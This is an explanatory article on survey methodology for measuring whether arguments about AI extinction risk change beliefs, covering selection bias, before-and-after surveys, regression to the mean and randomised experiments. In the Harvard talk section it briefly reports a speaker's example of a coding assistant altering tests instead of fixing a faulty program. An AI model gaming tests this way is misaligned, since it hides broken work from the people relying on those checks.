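# Measuring whether arguments about AI risk change beliefs or attract people who already agreed

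## How an audience can look persuaded when it was not

People who tell the public in talks, books, videos and interviews that advanced AI could cause human extinction want to know whether their arguments change minds. The usual measure is a person's risk estimate, the probability they give that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have studied how messages change beliefs since the 1940s, mostly using army films, election campaigns and partisan news. Their methods apply to AI risk with little adjustment.

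An organiser might hold a talk about AI risk, survey people some weeks later, and find that those who attended are far more worried than those who stayed away. The talk may have caused the whole difference, or it may have attracted people who were already worried. The survey results would look the same either way.

A March 2026 talk at Harvard University gives an idea of how large the starting difference can be. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 89 people who answered surveys both before and after the event initially estimated the risk at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%, but the Harvard version told people to assume that AI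 companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates.

Kestin and Soares also asked a question worded as in earlier polls, about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. After the talk, 96% agreed. An organiser with only the later figure and the national poll would have seen a gap of 26 points, but 23 of those points were there before Soares spoke. Some of the 23 may reflect the almost three years between the poll and the talk, as Kestin and Soares note.

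### Two beliefs, only one of them observed

The persuasion effect is the difference between what a person believes after encountering an argument and what the same person would have believed without it. If a listener leaves a talk with a risk estimate of 40 and would have said 30 that evening had they stayed home, the effect is 10 points. Nobody can observe both numbers, because the listener either attended the talk or did not. An answer from the week before only approximates the missing number, since the listener might have read an alarming news story in the meantime.

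Researchers therefore work with averages over groups. Three averages matter here:

- A₁ is the average risk estimate of the attenders after the talk.
- A₀ is the average the same attenders would have had at that moment without the talk.
- N₀ is the average of the people who did not attend.

The organiser's survey yields A₁ and N₀. Subtracting A₀ and adding it back splits the gap between them into two parts:

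A₁ − N₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − N₀)

The observed gap equals the average persuasion effect on those who heard the argument plus the gap that would have existed anyway. That second gap, A₀ − N₀, is audience selection, meaning differences in belief that existed before exposure and led people to seek out the argument. The equation is arithmetic and holds for any message and any audience, but both parts depend on A₀, which the survey does not measure.

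Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 attend a talk. Before the talk, their average risk estimate is 50, and the average among the other 800 is 25. The talk raises the attendees' average by 5 points.

| Group | People | Average without the talk | Average in the later survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenders | 200 | 50 | 55 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 25 | 25 |

The later gap is 30 points, of which 5 come from persuasion and 25 from selection. An organiser who credits the talk with all 30 overstates its effect sixfold. If the same talk worked as well on the other 800 people as it did on the attendees, it would raise them from 25 to 30, but an organiser planning from the 30-point figure would expect 55. Across all 1,000 people, the original talk raised the average from 30 to 31.

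Selection can also hide an effect. If the talk had drawn 200 sceptics who averaged 15 beforehand, the same 5-point persuasive effect would have raised their average to 20. That is still 5 points below everyone else's, so the organiser might conclude that the talk had reassured people.

Iyengar and Simon (2000), in *New Perspectives and Evidence on Political Communication and Campaign Effects*, describe a similar problem in a dispute over a 1992 American election survey. People who remembered a negative campaign advertisement were more likely to say they would vote, and one research team concluded that negative advertising raises turnout. But people who intend to vote follow campaigns more closely and so remember more advertisements. When a second team allowed for this, remembering a negative advertisement was associated with a lower intention to vote. This reversal does not prove that negative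 advertising keeps people at home, because such corrections rest on assumptions about what affects memory without affecting voting. It does show that the raw comparison was poor evidence of the advertisements' effect.

In the standard laboratory test of selection, people state a view and then choose what to read from a list in which half the items agree with them. In a review of such studies, reported by the University of Illinois News Bureau, people picked agreeing material 67% of the time and opposing material 33%. The source alone can determine what people choose. *A New Era of Minimal Effects?* (Bennett and Iyengar, 2008) describes an experiment that attached the names of different news organisations to identical headlines. Republicans favoured whatever carried the Fox News label and Democrats avoided it, even when the story was about travel or sport. But in an earlier study, which gave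 registered voters a disc of speeches and advertisements from the 2000 presidential campaign, Republicans leaned towards their own candidate's material and Democrats showed no preference. The strength of selection varies with the topic, the period and the public, so researchers cannot apply a standard correction for it.

Some people who arrived already worried may have met the same argument before, in a book or a podcast, and been persuaded then. That persuasion would be real, but this talk would not have caused it. Of the 89 people at Harvard, 42 said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or knew it at expert level. However, the people in that audience who knew the arguments well did not arrive significantly more worried than the rest.

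### Why chance removes the selection gap

Now suppose the organiser tosses a coin for each of the 1,000 people. Those who get heads are assigned to hear the talk, those who get tails are the control group and do not hear it, and everyone complies. Each group of about 500 will contain roughly 100 people who would have come by choice and 400 who would not, so each starts with an average near 30. If the talk adds 5 points to everybody who hears it, the later averages are about 35 and 30, and the gap of 5 is the persuasion effect.

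The coin flip does not depend on what people believe, so the average belief in the control group, those who got tails, is a fair estimate of what those who got heads would have believed without the talk. The flip also balances, on average, traits that nobody thought to measure. Comparing attenders with non-attenders of the same age, education and politics is less reliable, because two people who match on all of these can still differ in how much they worry about AI, and that worry may be why only one of them came.

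Random assignment balances groups on average, but any two groups can still differ by chance. If individual risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison of two groups of 500 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, small enough to detect a 5-point effect. With 50 people in each group, the margin is nearly 10 points, and a 5-point effect could not be reliably distinguished from chance.

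The balance also depends on keeping people in the groups the coin flip assigned them to. If half of those who got heads skip the talk and the organiser drops them from the comparison, the remaining half are again people who chose to come.

### Hovland's explanation of two conflicting literatures

Experiments and surveys of real audiences produced different results about the power of persuasion for years, which is odd if random assignment solves the problem. The best-known attempt to explain the difference came from Carl Hovland, a Yale psychologist. Shepard (1998), in *Carl Iver Hovland*, lists attitude change among the fields to which Hovland made singularly important contributions. During the Second World War, Hovland had run controlled experiments on how films affected American soldiers, who did not know they were taking part. Hovland, Lumsdaine and Sheffield report this work in *Experiments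 on mass communication*.

Experimenters in this tradition often found large changes in opinion, but survey researchers, who asked people about the messages they had met in ordinary life, found that few had changed their opinions at all. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University followed voters in Erie County, Ohio, through the 1940 presidential campaign. Only 8% changed their minds between May and November, and those who did had paid very little attention to political media.

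Hovland (1959), in *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, argued that experiments and surveys covered different people. An experimenter shows the message to everyone in the study, including those who would never have sought it out. In ordinary life people choose what they listen to, and the audience consists largely of people who already agree and can't be persuaded much further.

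The talk with 1,000 people shows how both findings can be right. Suppose it adds 5 points to the 200 who would come by choice but would add 15 to the other 800 if they heard it. An experiment that randomly assigns all 1,000 to hear the talk or not will find an average effect of about 13 points, which is what the talk could do if everyone heard it. A researcher who somehow measured the effect on only those who chose to come would find 5.

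Self-selection can make an argument look weaker or stronger than it is. Someone who looks for change within a voluntary audience sees little and may conclude that the argument is weak, when it has not reached the people it would persuade. Comparing the same audience with everyone else shows a wide gap, which may make the argument seem powerful even if its members already agreed.

Hovland attributed only part of the conflict between experiments and surveys to self-selection. Another cause is that people who encounter a message in ordinary life go on to discuss it with friends and family, which a laboratory session leaves out. Iyengar and Simon give further reasons to distrust small survey effects. Rival campaigns cancel each other out. People also forget what they have seen. In one set of experiments, more than half of the participants could not recall an advertisement half an hour after seeing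 it. A survey that sorts people by what they remember hearing will therefore put many of them in the wrong group, which makes any real effect harder to detect. Because of these other causes, the gap between experimental and survey results doesn't measure how much self-selection matters.

His point still limits what a randomised study can settle. Bennett and Iyengar conclude from it that experimental control makes a study less representative of a world in which people choose what they watch. De Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and Berinsky give the same warning in *Polarization and Media Usage*, a review of research on partisan news. Random assignment gives a sound answer for the people in the study under its conditions, but that answer may not carry over to people who pick their own talks. To recover the 5 points for the voluntary audience, a study must record what participants would have chosen.

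### A changed answer, a changed belief and a sound argument

Every number so far comes from survey answers, which can change without a change in belief. *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) starts from the common observation that people can conform outwardly to their group's norms without accepting them. According to *Attitude change* (Wood, 2000), researchers traditionally assumed that lasting private change comes from wanting to be correct, which they distinguished from wanting to fit in with social norms. Someone who has just spent an hour with an earnest speaker and a sympathetic crowd may have both motives. If their answer moves from 50 to 60, the survey doesn't show why. Randomly assigning people to hear the talk doesn't solve this problem, because only those who heard it were exposed to the social pressure in the room.

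Even a real change of belief is not evidence that the argument is correct. If a talk on the dangers of AI raised risk estimates by 5 points in one randomised study, and a talk dismissing those dangers lowered them by 5 in another, both effects could be genuine even though the speakers contradict each other. People respond to a speaker's confidence, standing and vivid examples as well as to reasons. Likewise, an argument that changes no minds may still be correct, because the audience may have already known and accepted it. Judging whether the risk is real requires evidence about AI, which a survey of listeners can't provide.

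### Other sources of error

Even when a study controls for selection, other errors can make it look as if beliefs changed when they did not, or distort the size of a real change. A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions twice. Without a comparison group, researchers cannot separate the argument's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in between, which may include growing public worry about AI unrelated to the talk. People who report on their own change of mind have to reconstruct what they used to think, and they can get it wrong. Respondents may also change their answers because of what they guess the researcher wants to find, which is called a demand effect. Attrition, the loss of participants between the start of a study and a later measurement, biases the result when the people who leave differ from those who stay, and researchers can sometimes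 only set limits on how large that bias could be. Effects also fade, so a study that stops at the end of the talk cannot establish durability, the share of an immediate persuasion effect that remains at a later measurement.

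## Surveying the same audience before and after

Most organisers cannot toss a coin for each person who wants to hear a talk, but they can ask the audience for its views before the speaker begins. Call the attenders' average risk estimate at that point B. With A₁ and A₀ as before, their later averages with and without the talk, the change from B to A₁ splits in two:

A₁ − B = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − B)

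A₁ − A₀ is the persuasion effect, and A₀ − B is how much the attenders' answers would have changed between the two surveys anyway. The calculation doesn't include non-attenders, so stable differences between them and the attenders can't affect the result. For the 200 attenders who started at 50 and ended at 55, a before-and-after survey gives 5 points, while the comparison with non-attenders gave 30.

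That answer is right only if A₀ − B is zero, and a survey of a single audience can't show whether it is. Campbell and Stanley (1966) classed this method as "pre-experimental" and counted it as a true experiment only with a control group added.

### Why answers move without an argument

One reason answers can change between two surveys is the news. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, asked people in December 2022 and again in April 2023 what might cause human extinction. ChatGPT had just become famous, and the share who named AI unprompted rose from about 7% to 12%. Anyone who surveyed people before and after a course on AI risk during those months would have attributed some of that rise to the course.

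People also change on their own. The textbook chapter *Quasi-Experimental Research* cites a review in which depressed patients on waiting lists improved by 10 to 15% before they received any treatment. Worry about AI could also change on its own. Someone who starts to worry in January may go to a talk in March because of that worry, and might have been more worried by April even without the talk.

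Answering a question can itself start people thinking, an effect that *One-Group Designs*, another textbook chapter, calls testing. A person who has never put a number on the risk of extinction may write 10%, think about it and write 20% an hour later. Or they may remember the 10% and repeat it to be consistent. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared experiments that asked the same question before and after a message with experiments that asked it only afterwards, and the results tended to agree. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults and found that asking beforehand shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average. Both studies used randomised experiments, where a change caused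 by the repeated question alone would occur in every group and cancel out when the groups are compared. The results therefore don't show how much repeating a question changes the answers of an audience that has no control group.

Surveys can also miss persuasion because of a ceiling effect. Someone who chose the highest answer before a talk cannot choose a higher one afterward, however persuasive the speaker is. This problem is worst when the audience arrives already convinced. *Longitudinal randomised controlled trials in rehabilitation post-stroke* analyses data with the same problem, in which patients who began with perfect physical functioning showed no improvement, even if the therapy helped others.

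Even if none of this happens and A₀ − B is zero, the remaining persuasion effect is only the effect on people who came. *Harvard Science Book Talk*, the Harvard University web page that announced the talk by Soares, said that the race to build superhuman AI "has put us on the path to extinction". People who read that and choose to attend may be more willing than most to accept the argument. Or, as Hovland thought, they may already agree with it so fully that their views have little room to change. Surveying them twice doesn't show how the people who stayed at home would have responded.

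### Regression to the mean

People's answers to hard questions vary from day to day. A person may put the risk of extinction at 40% one day and 20% another without having learned or reconsidered anything. If a researcher selects people for their extreme first answers, some of them will have been extreme only that day, and the group's next answers will on average be closer to the middle. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* traces the first description of it to Francis Galton, who had found that tall parents have, on average, children shorter than themselves.

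Suppose 400 people each have a settled view of the risk, which is 30 for half of them and 50 for the rest. On any given day, each person is equally likely to answer 10 points above or 10 points below their settled view. They answer twice, and nobody hears an argument in between.

| First answer | People | Average second answer | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 30 | +10 |
| 40 | 200 | 40 | 0 |
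| 60 | 100 | 50 | −10 |

Everyone who first said 20 has a settled view of 30 and happened to answer below it that day, so their second answers average 30. The average of all 400 people is 40 both times. But a researcher who invited only the 100 sceptics would see their average rise by 10 points even if the talk had no effect, and a talk that added 5 points would seem to add 15. If the 100 most worried people heard the same talk, their average would fall by 5 points, and the talk would seem to have reassured them.

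In a case like this, the expected second answer of people whose first answer was x is

m + r × (x − m)

where m is the average of the whole population and r is the correlation between first and second answers. Here m is 40 and r is 0.5, so people who said 60 average 50 the next time. The noisier the answers, the smaller r is and the further the extremes fall back.

Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, showed that regression to the mean can make a psychological effect appear where there is none. In one experiment, 13 students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces twice, half an hour apart. The computer assigned each face an average rating from other students but never displayed it. When Yu and Chen used the same analysis as earlier research on conformity, the students' second ratings appeared to have moved towards the peer ratings they had never seen. The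 effect vanished when Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings. They then had 15 students estimate their own chances of suffering 80 misfortunes, again with no feedback. The students seemed to revise their estimates more after good news than after bad, although they had received neither. This second experiment is the closer parallel to a survey of risk estimates, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

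Yu and Chen recommend a control group, among other remedies, because its members regress as much as everyone else. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes patients who enrol when their symptoms are at a peak and then drift back to their usual state. Similarly, if people go to a talk about AI in a week when they are unusually alarmed, their estimates of the risk will tend to fall afterwards, and a before-and-after survey without a control group will understate how much the talk raised them.

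### The talk at Harvard

The survey by Kestin and Soares, whose starting figures showed how far an audience can differ from the public, used this design. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on 11 March 2026. According to *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), a report in the campus newspaper The Tech, he told the audience that engineers train AI systems without understanding what goes on inside them, and that trained systems pursue stand-ins for the goals their makers intended. One example was a coding assistant that sometimes alters the tests when told to fix a faulty program. Soares argued for stopping the development of superintelligence altogether.

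Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The survey therefore measured the effect of the whole evening, including the objections, rather than the effect of the argument alone.

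About 180 people attended and could scan a code to answer anonymous surveys before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. They also said how confident they were in that answer and whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only the second survey included a question about how much they had heard about the subject before that day. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across both surveys, so it is unclear what the others thought.

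Among those 89, the average risk estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of at least 29 rises among 35 changes would be about 1 in 17,000, so random variation is not a serious explanation. The calculation does not rule out other influences that push answers upwards, such as a wish to agree with the speaker.

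Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but the size of that rise is largely a result of the answer ranges. They gave each range the value of its midpoint, so someone who went from 59% to 61% counts as a rise of 20 points, while someone who went from 41% to 59% counts as no change. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, and the next value it could take above 50% was 70%, so a few respondents crossing 60% can be enough to raise it by 20 points. The 6-point rise in the average is also rough, but it gives a better idea of the size of the shift.

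On the question about global priorities, 83 of the 89 people agreed beforehand, so only six more could have come to agree, and the total rose by two. Strong agreement had more room to grow and rose from 73% to 85%, or by about 11 people. Measuring only overall agreement would therefore probably understate the evening's effect on people's views.

These changes may not apply to other people, because the audience began far more worried than the voters, students and AI researchers in the earlier surveys. Its median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the 1,321 AI researchers. The two surveys differed in date and wording, and Kestin and Soares point out that the researchers typed in their own figures instead of choosing a range. Researchers are also a selected group. Their knowledge of the technical difficulties might raise their estimates, while their choice of career might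 lower them.

None of those differences distorts the 6-point rise, which comes entirely from the audience's own answers. But that audience already put the chance of extinction or something like it at roughly 50%. The same evening might shift people who start at 5% by less or by more.

### Newcomers and experts

Kestin and Soares emphasise that the change depended on how much people said they already knew.

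| Prior familiarity | People | Rose | Unchanged | Fell | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Among the 15 people who had heard a little, nine gave higher estimates after the event and none gave lower ones, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times if each change were equally likely to go either way. One further person had heard nothing. Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for this pattern, since Kestin and Soares grouped people by familiarity, not by their first estimates, and the groups started at similar levels. We can reasonably conclude that newcomers in that hall gave higher answers after the event, and that they changed their answers more often than the people who called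 themselves well informed.

This is much weaker evidence that newcomers in general are easier to persuade. These 15 people chose to spend an evening on the subject, unlike most people who know little about it. Because they were not randomly assigned to be newcomers, they may also have differed from the better-informed attendees in age, occupation or trust in the speaker.

Another problem is that the familiarity question was asked after the talk, so people's reactions may have affected their answers. Attendees who found the talk eye-opening may decide that they had known very little, while those who heard nothing new may report having known a great deal. The groups would then partly reflect reactions to the talk, and some of the gradient would appear even if actual familiarity made no difference. Asking the question beforehand would have easily avoided this.

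People who had already heard a lot about AI risk did not arrive with higher estimates than newcomers. We would expect them to if an hour of argument adds 12 points to a newcomer's estimate and the increase lasts. The increase may fade, or people who keep reading may also come across good rebuttals. It is equally possible that the few newcomers who attend such an event are unusually worried from the start.

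Two of the ten experts lowered their estimates, and the other eight did not change theirs. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments, but they call the evidence for a downward trend weak, and two people are too few to support that explanation.

Kestin and Soares put more weight on confidence, which rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. They take it as a sign of real belief change that people whose risk estimates rose also tended to become more confident, though the correlation was modest (0.29). A persuasive speaker and a sympathetic crowd could raise both answers, so the correlation does little to distinguish considered belief from the influence of the setting.

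Soares gave the talk, Kestin moderated it, and they wrote up the results together. Soares also leads an organisation whose case the talk presented. Their involvement is a reason to look at the counts before the wording, though not to doubt the counts themselves, and their paper lists most of the design's weaknesses. But the paper also concludes that the event "produced" the shifts, which a survey without a control group can't establish by itself.

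### The media surveys of 2023

An earlier study avoided relying on a self-selected audience. In March 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory published Alexia Georgiadis's study of ten news articles and videos, including a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and three pieces from the Dutch press. Georgiadis recruited 50 American or Dutch adults for each item through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century, read or watched the item, and then estimated it again. Their average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, but the study had no control group.

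These participants had not gone looking for an argument about AI, so the result is better evidence than the Harvard survey about people who would never attend a talk. But the sample still doesn't represent the public. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) presented the findings on a discussion forum, where Peter Wildeford pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

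Another reader, Vasco Grilo, objected that the study counted any rise in a participant's estimate as increased awareness, but counted a fall as no effect, the same as no change. If 50 people watched a video that had no influence on them, 20 might still give a slightly higher estimate the second time, 20 a slightly lower one and 10 the same, because people's answers vary somewhat from one survey to the next. The average change would be zero, but the study's rule would count the video as raising awareness in 40% of viewers, because it ignores the 20 falls that show the rises are noise.

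Variation of that size is realistic. In three of the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, respondents changed about 30% of their answers the second time they were asked, and in half of those cases they said their view had not changed.

Otto replied that the study had also examined average changes. These are much safer, because falls offset rises and random variation alone would not be expected to raise the average of a group that nobody had selected for its first answers. The increase from 13.5% to 20.3% therefore needs another explanation, whether persuasion or the hint that participants took from being shown an item about AI and extinction.

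The study's best-known figure came from a different question, which asked participants to list three events that might cause human extinction. On average, 40% of participants named AI for the first time or ranked it higher after seeing an item, with a range from 26% to 64%. The same one-sided rule applied, but wobble probably contributed less here because few people had named AI at first, so few could drop it. A more likely problem is that people who have just watched a video about AI and extinction will think of AI when asked about extinction, so their answers may show little about what they believe.

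In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven more news items and 350 Americans, again 50 for each item. Average risk estimates rose by about 4 to 11 points, with the largest rise after a *Time* article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-author of Soares's book, called for AI development to be shut down. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets persuade better, but a Fox News video raised estimates by about 8 points, as much as an item from *The Economist*, and another *Time* article raised them by only 4. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for each item would have a margin of error of about 4 points, so much of the ranking could be due to chance.

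### What an hour rules out

One argument for surveys like the one at Harvard is that they are easy to run. Kestin and Soares needed only a code on a screen and a few minutes of the audience's time. They also reached people who had come on a Wednesday evening to hear this argument from one of its leading advocates, in a crowd and with a chance to respond. Researchers who pay strangers to read a paragraph on a screen measure responses in a different situation.

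The short interval helps more. The surveys were only about an hour apart, so A₀ − B, the change that would have happened anyway, is likely to be small. A news story could hardly have reached so many of the 89 people without anyone mentioning it, and opinions seldom change much in an hour. Regression to the mean would, if anything, have made a worried audience appear less worried. Something in the hall therefore almost certainly caused the 6-point rise, but the survey cannot separate the effects of Soares's reasons, the crowd's reactions and answering the same question twice.

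An organiser could survey a random half of the audience only before the talk and the other half only after it, so that nobody has an earlier answer to remember. The result would be less precise, because it would no longer compare each person with themselves. If all 180 people in the hall responded, and the standard deviation were the 25 points assumed earlier, two groups of 90 would give a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide to detect a rise of 6.

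## Assigning AI risk messages at random

Researchers who survey an audience before and after a message must assume that the answers would not have changed without it. A control group makes that assumption unnecessary. Researchers who can't randomly assign people to attend a lecture usually run the experiment in an online survey, where software randomly chooses which participants see a message.

### From recruitment to result

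Suppose a team wants to know whether a one-page case for AI extinction risk raises people's risk estimates. The team must first decide how many people to recruit, because detecting small effects requires large groups. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which reports two experiments about science funding and satellites, had a target of 300 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. If individual risk estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, that effect is about 6 points. To have the same chance of detecting a 2-point effect, the team would need about 2,450 people per group.

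Once people agree to take part, the software assigns each person at random to the message group or the control group. The message group reads the AI risk message, and then everyone answers the same questions. If the message group averages 34 and the control group 30, the estimated effect is 4 points. With 300 people per group, the margin of error is also about 4 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 8.

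The team can narrow the margin of error by adjusting for things it measured before the message, such as age, politics or an earlier risk estimate. It should not adjust for anything it measured afterwards, such as how well people remember the message, because that would reintroduce selection bias.

Most studies also ask many questions, which makes it more likely that at least one apparent effect is due to chance. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the message had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. If a message affects none of 20 independent outcomes, a team that tests them all has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses before collecting data, stops researchers from picking out a chance result later. They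 can also correct the p-values, most simply by multiplying each one by the number of tests, so that 0.01 becomes 0.20 with 20 tests.

### What the control group reads

The control group can read nothing at all (an empty control), a placebo message that resembles the real one but lacks its argument, or a rival message that argues for something else. The choice changes what the experiment measures. In this invented example, chance has divided people into four groups:

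| What the group reads | Average risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 |
| A neutral article about AI data centres | 32 |
| A warning about AI and jobs | 36 |
| The case for extinction risk | 37 |

The extinction article raises risk estimates by 7 points compared with no article, 5 compared with the neutral article and 1 compared with the warning about jobs. All three figures are correct. The 7 points include any effect of being reminded of AI just before the question, so the comparison with the neutral article is more useful for judging whether the article's reasons persuade people. The 1-point difference is useful to an editor choosing between the two warnings to raise risk estimates, but a reader who sees only that figure might conclude that the extinction article has almost no effect.

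Placebos are hard to choose. An argument about music would control for the effect of having just read an argument, but not for the effect of being reminded of AI. A neutral article about AI, such as one on data centres, would control for both, but its subject may alarm some readers. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) found that researchers choose placebos inconsistently. Porter and Velez recommend using many different placebos so that the quirks of individual texts average out, and they used the language model GPT-2 to write theirs.

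A study can also include more than one comparison group. *The As-If Machine* tested an AI tool that gives people personalised what-if scenarios. Some participants used the tool, some read a text written in the style of an expert, and some used an interactive placebo. Comparing the tool with the placebo removes the effect of interacting with something on a screen, while comparing it with the text shows whether it does better than ordinary writing.

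### Headlines about extinction

Critics often complain that warnings that AI could cause human extinction divert attention from harm AI already does, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people.

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, the paid platform that the Existential Risk Observatory had used, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

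Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening text. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items, all in the style of *The New York Times*, so that what the groups read would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

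Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes. In the second and third studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
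| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.01 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
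| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.01 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. At the usual threshold, we would expect three or four of them to look significant even if the headlines had no effect.

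The two results on the five-point scale are solid. An increase of 0.25 is equivalent to a quarter of the participants moving up one step and the rest not moving. The result on the ten-point scale is weaker. The estimate was 0.31, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so it is compatible with almost no effect and also with an effect of the same relative size as on the five-point scale, which would be about 0.56.

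Part of the increase may have little to do with extinction. In the first study, the same headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18, almost two thirds as much. People who have just read five alarming items about AI may rate it as more capable of harm of any kind. Comparing them with a control group that read no headlines cannot separate this general reaction from a response to the headlines' specific message.

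The capability question was also ambiguous. Participants said how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and a person can believe that AI could cause a catastrophe without believing that it will. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first study, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact. But the effects they report for existential risk in the article's text are all on capability, so none of them can be converted into a change in the kind of risk estimate that Soares's audience gave.

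Most of the results go against the complaint about distraction, with ratings of immediate harms rising slightly or not changing. The exception is the second study, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 and the adjusted p-value was just above the significance threshold. That result did not recur in the larger third study, where the estimate was +0.11 with a margin of error of about 0.3. This rules out a fall of 0.42 among its participants but not a small one. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is fair and somewhat weaker than the claim in their title.

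Their surveys could also have missed the kind of distraction critics have in mind. Newspapers have limited space and governments have limited time, so they may neglect bias simply because extinction takes up that space and time. This is unlikely to happen in a survey that asks every participant about both.

### Statements about the economy

Another large experiment shows that opinions can move far without much action following. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three fictitious political statements about AI and automation, none of which concerned extinction. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, the optimistic one predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and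 the balanced one combined the two.

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These estimates are more precise than those from smaller studies, partly because the groups were large and Battiston and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as education, income and occupation.

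They also offered participants a choice of three real Change.org petitions. Reading the optimistic or the balanced statement made people about 3 points less willing to sign one, even though the balanced statement had increased the demand for intervention. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they intended to sign, but only about 3% did. A study that measured only intentions would have greatly overstated how many people were ready to act.

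### Tests that rank messages

Campaigners often want to know which of several messages works best, and they can find out without measuring anybody's beliefs. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and Scala, who work at the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. In October 2025 the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

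Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which was the least. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also scored well, while those about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk ranked last or second to last among the themes in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

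This test did not measure belief change. Trippenbach and colleagues describe no control group and no question, before or after the messages, about how likely or serious the risks are. The test randomized which messages appeared together, but it did not randomly assign people to see or not see a particular theme. Each participant got 15 questions with four messages each, so each of the 18 messages came up about three times per person.

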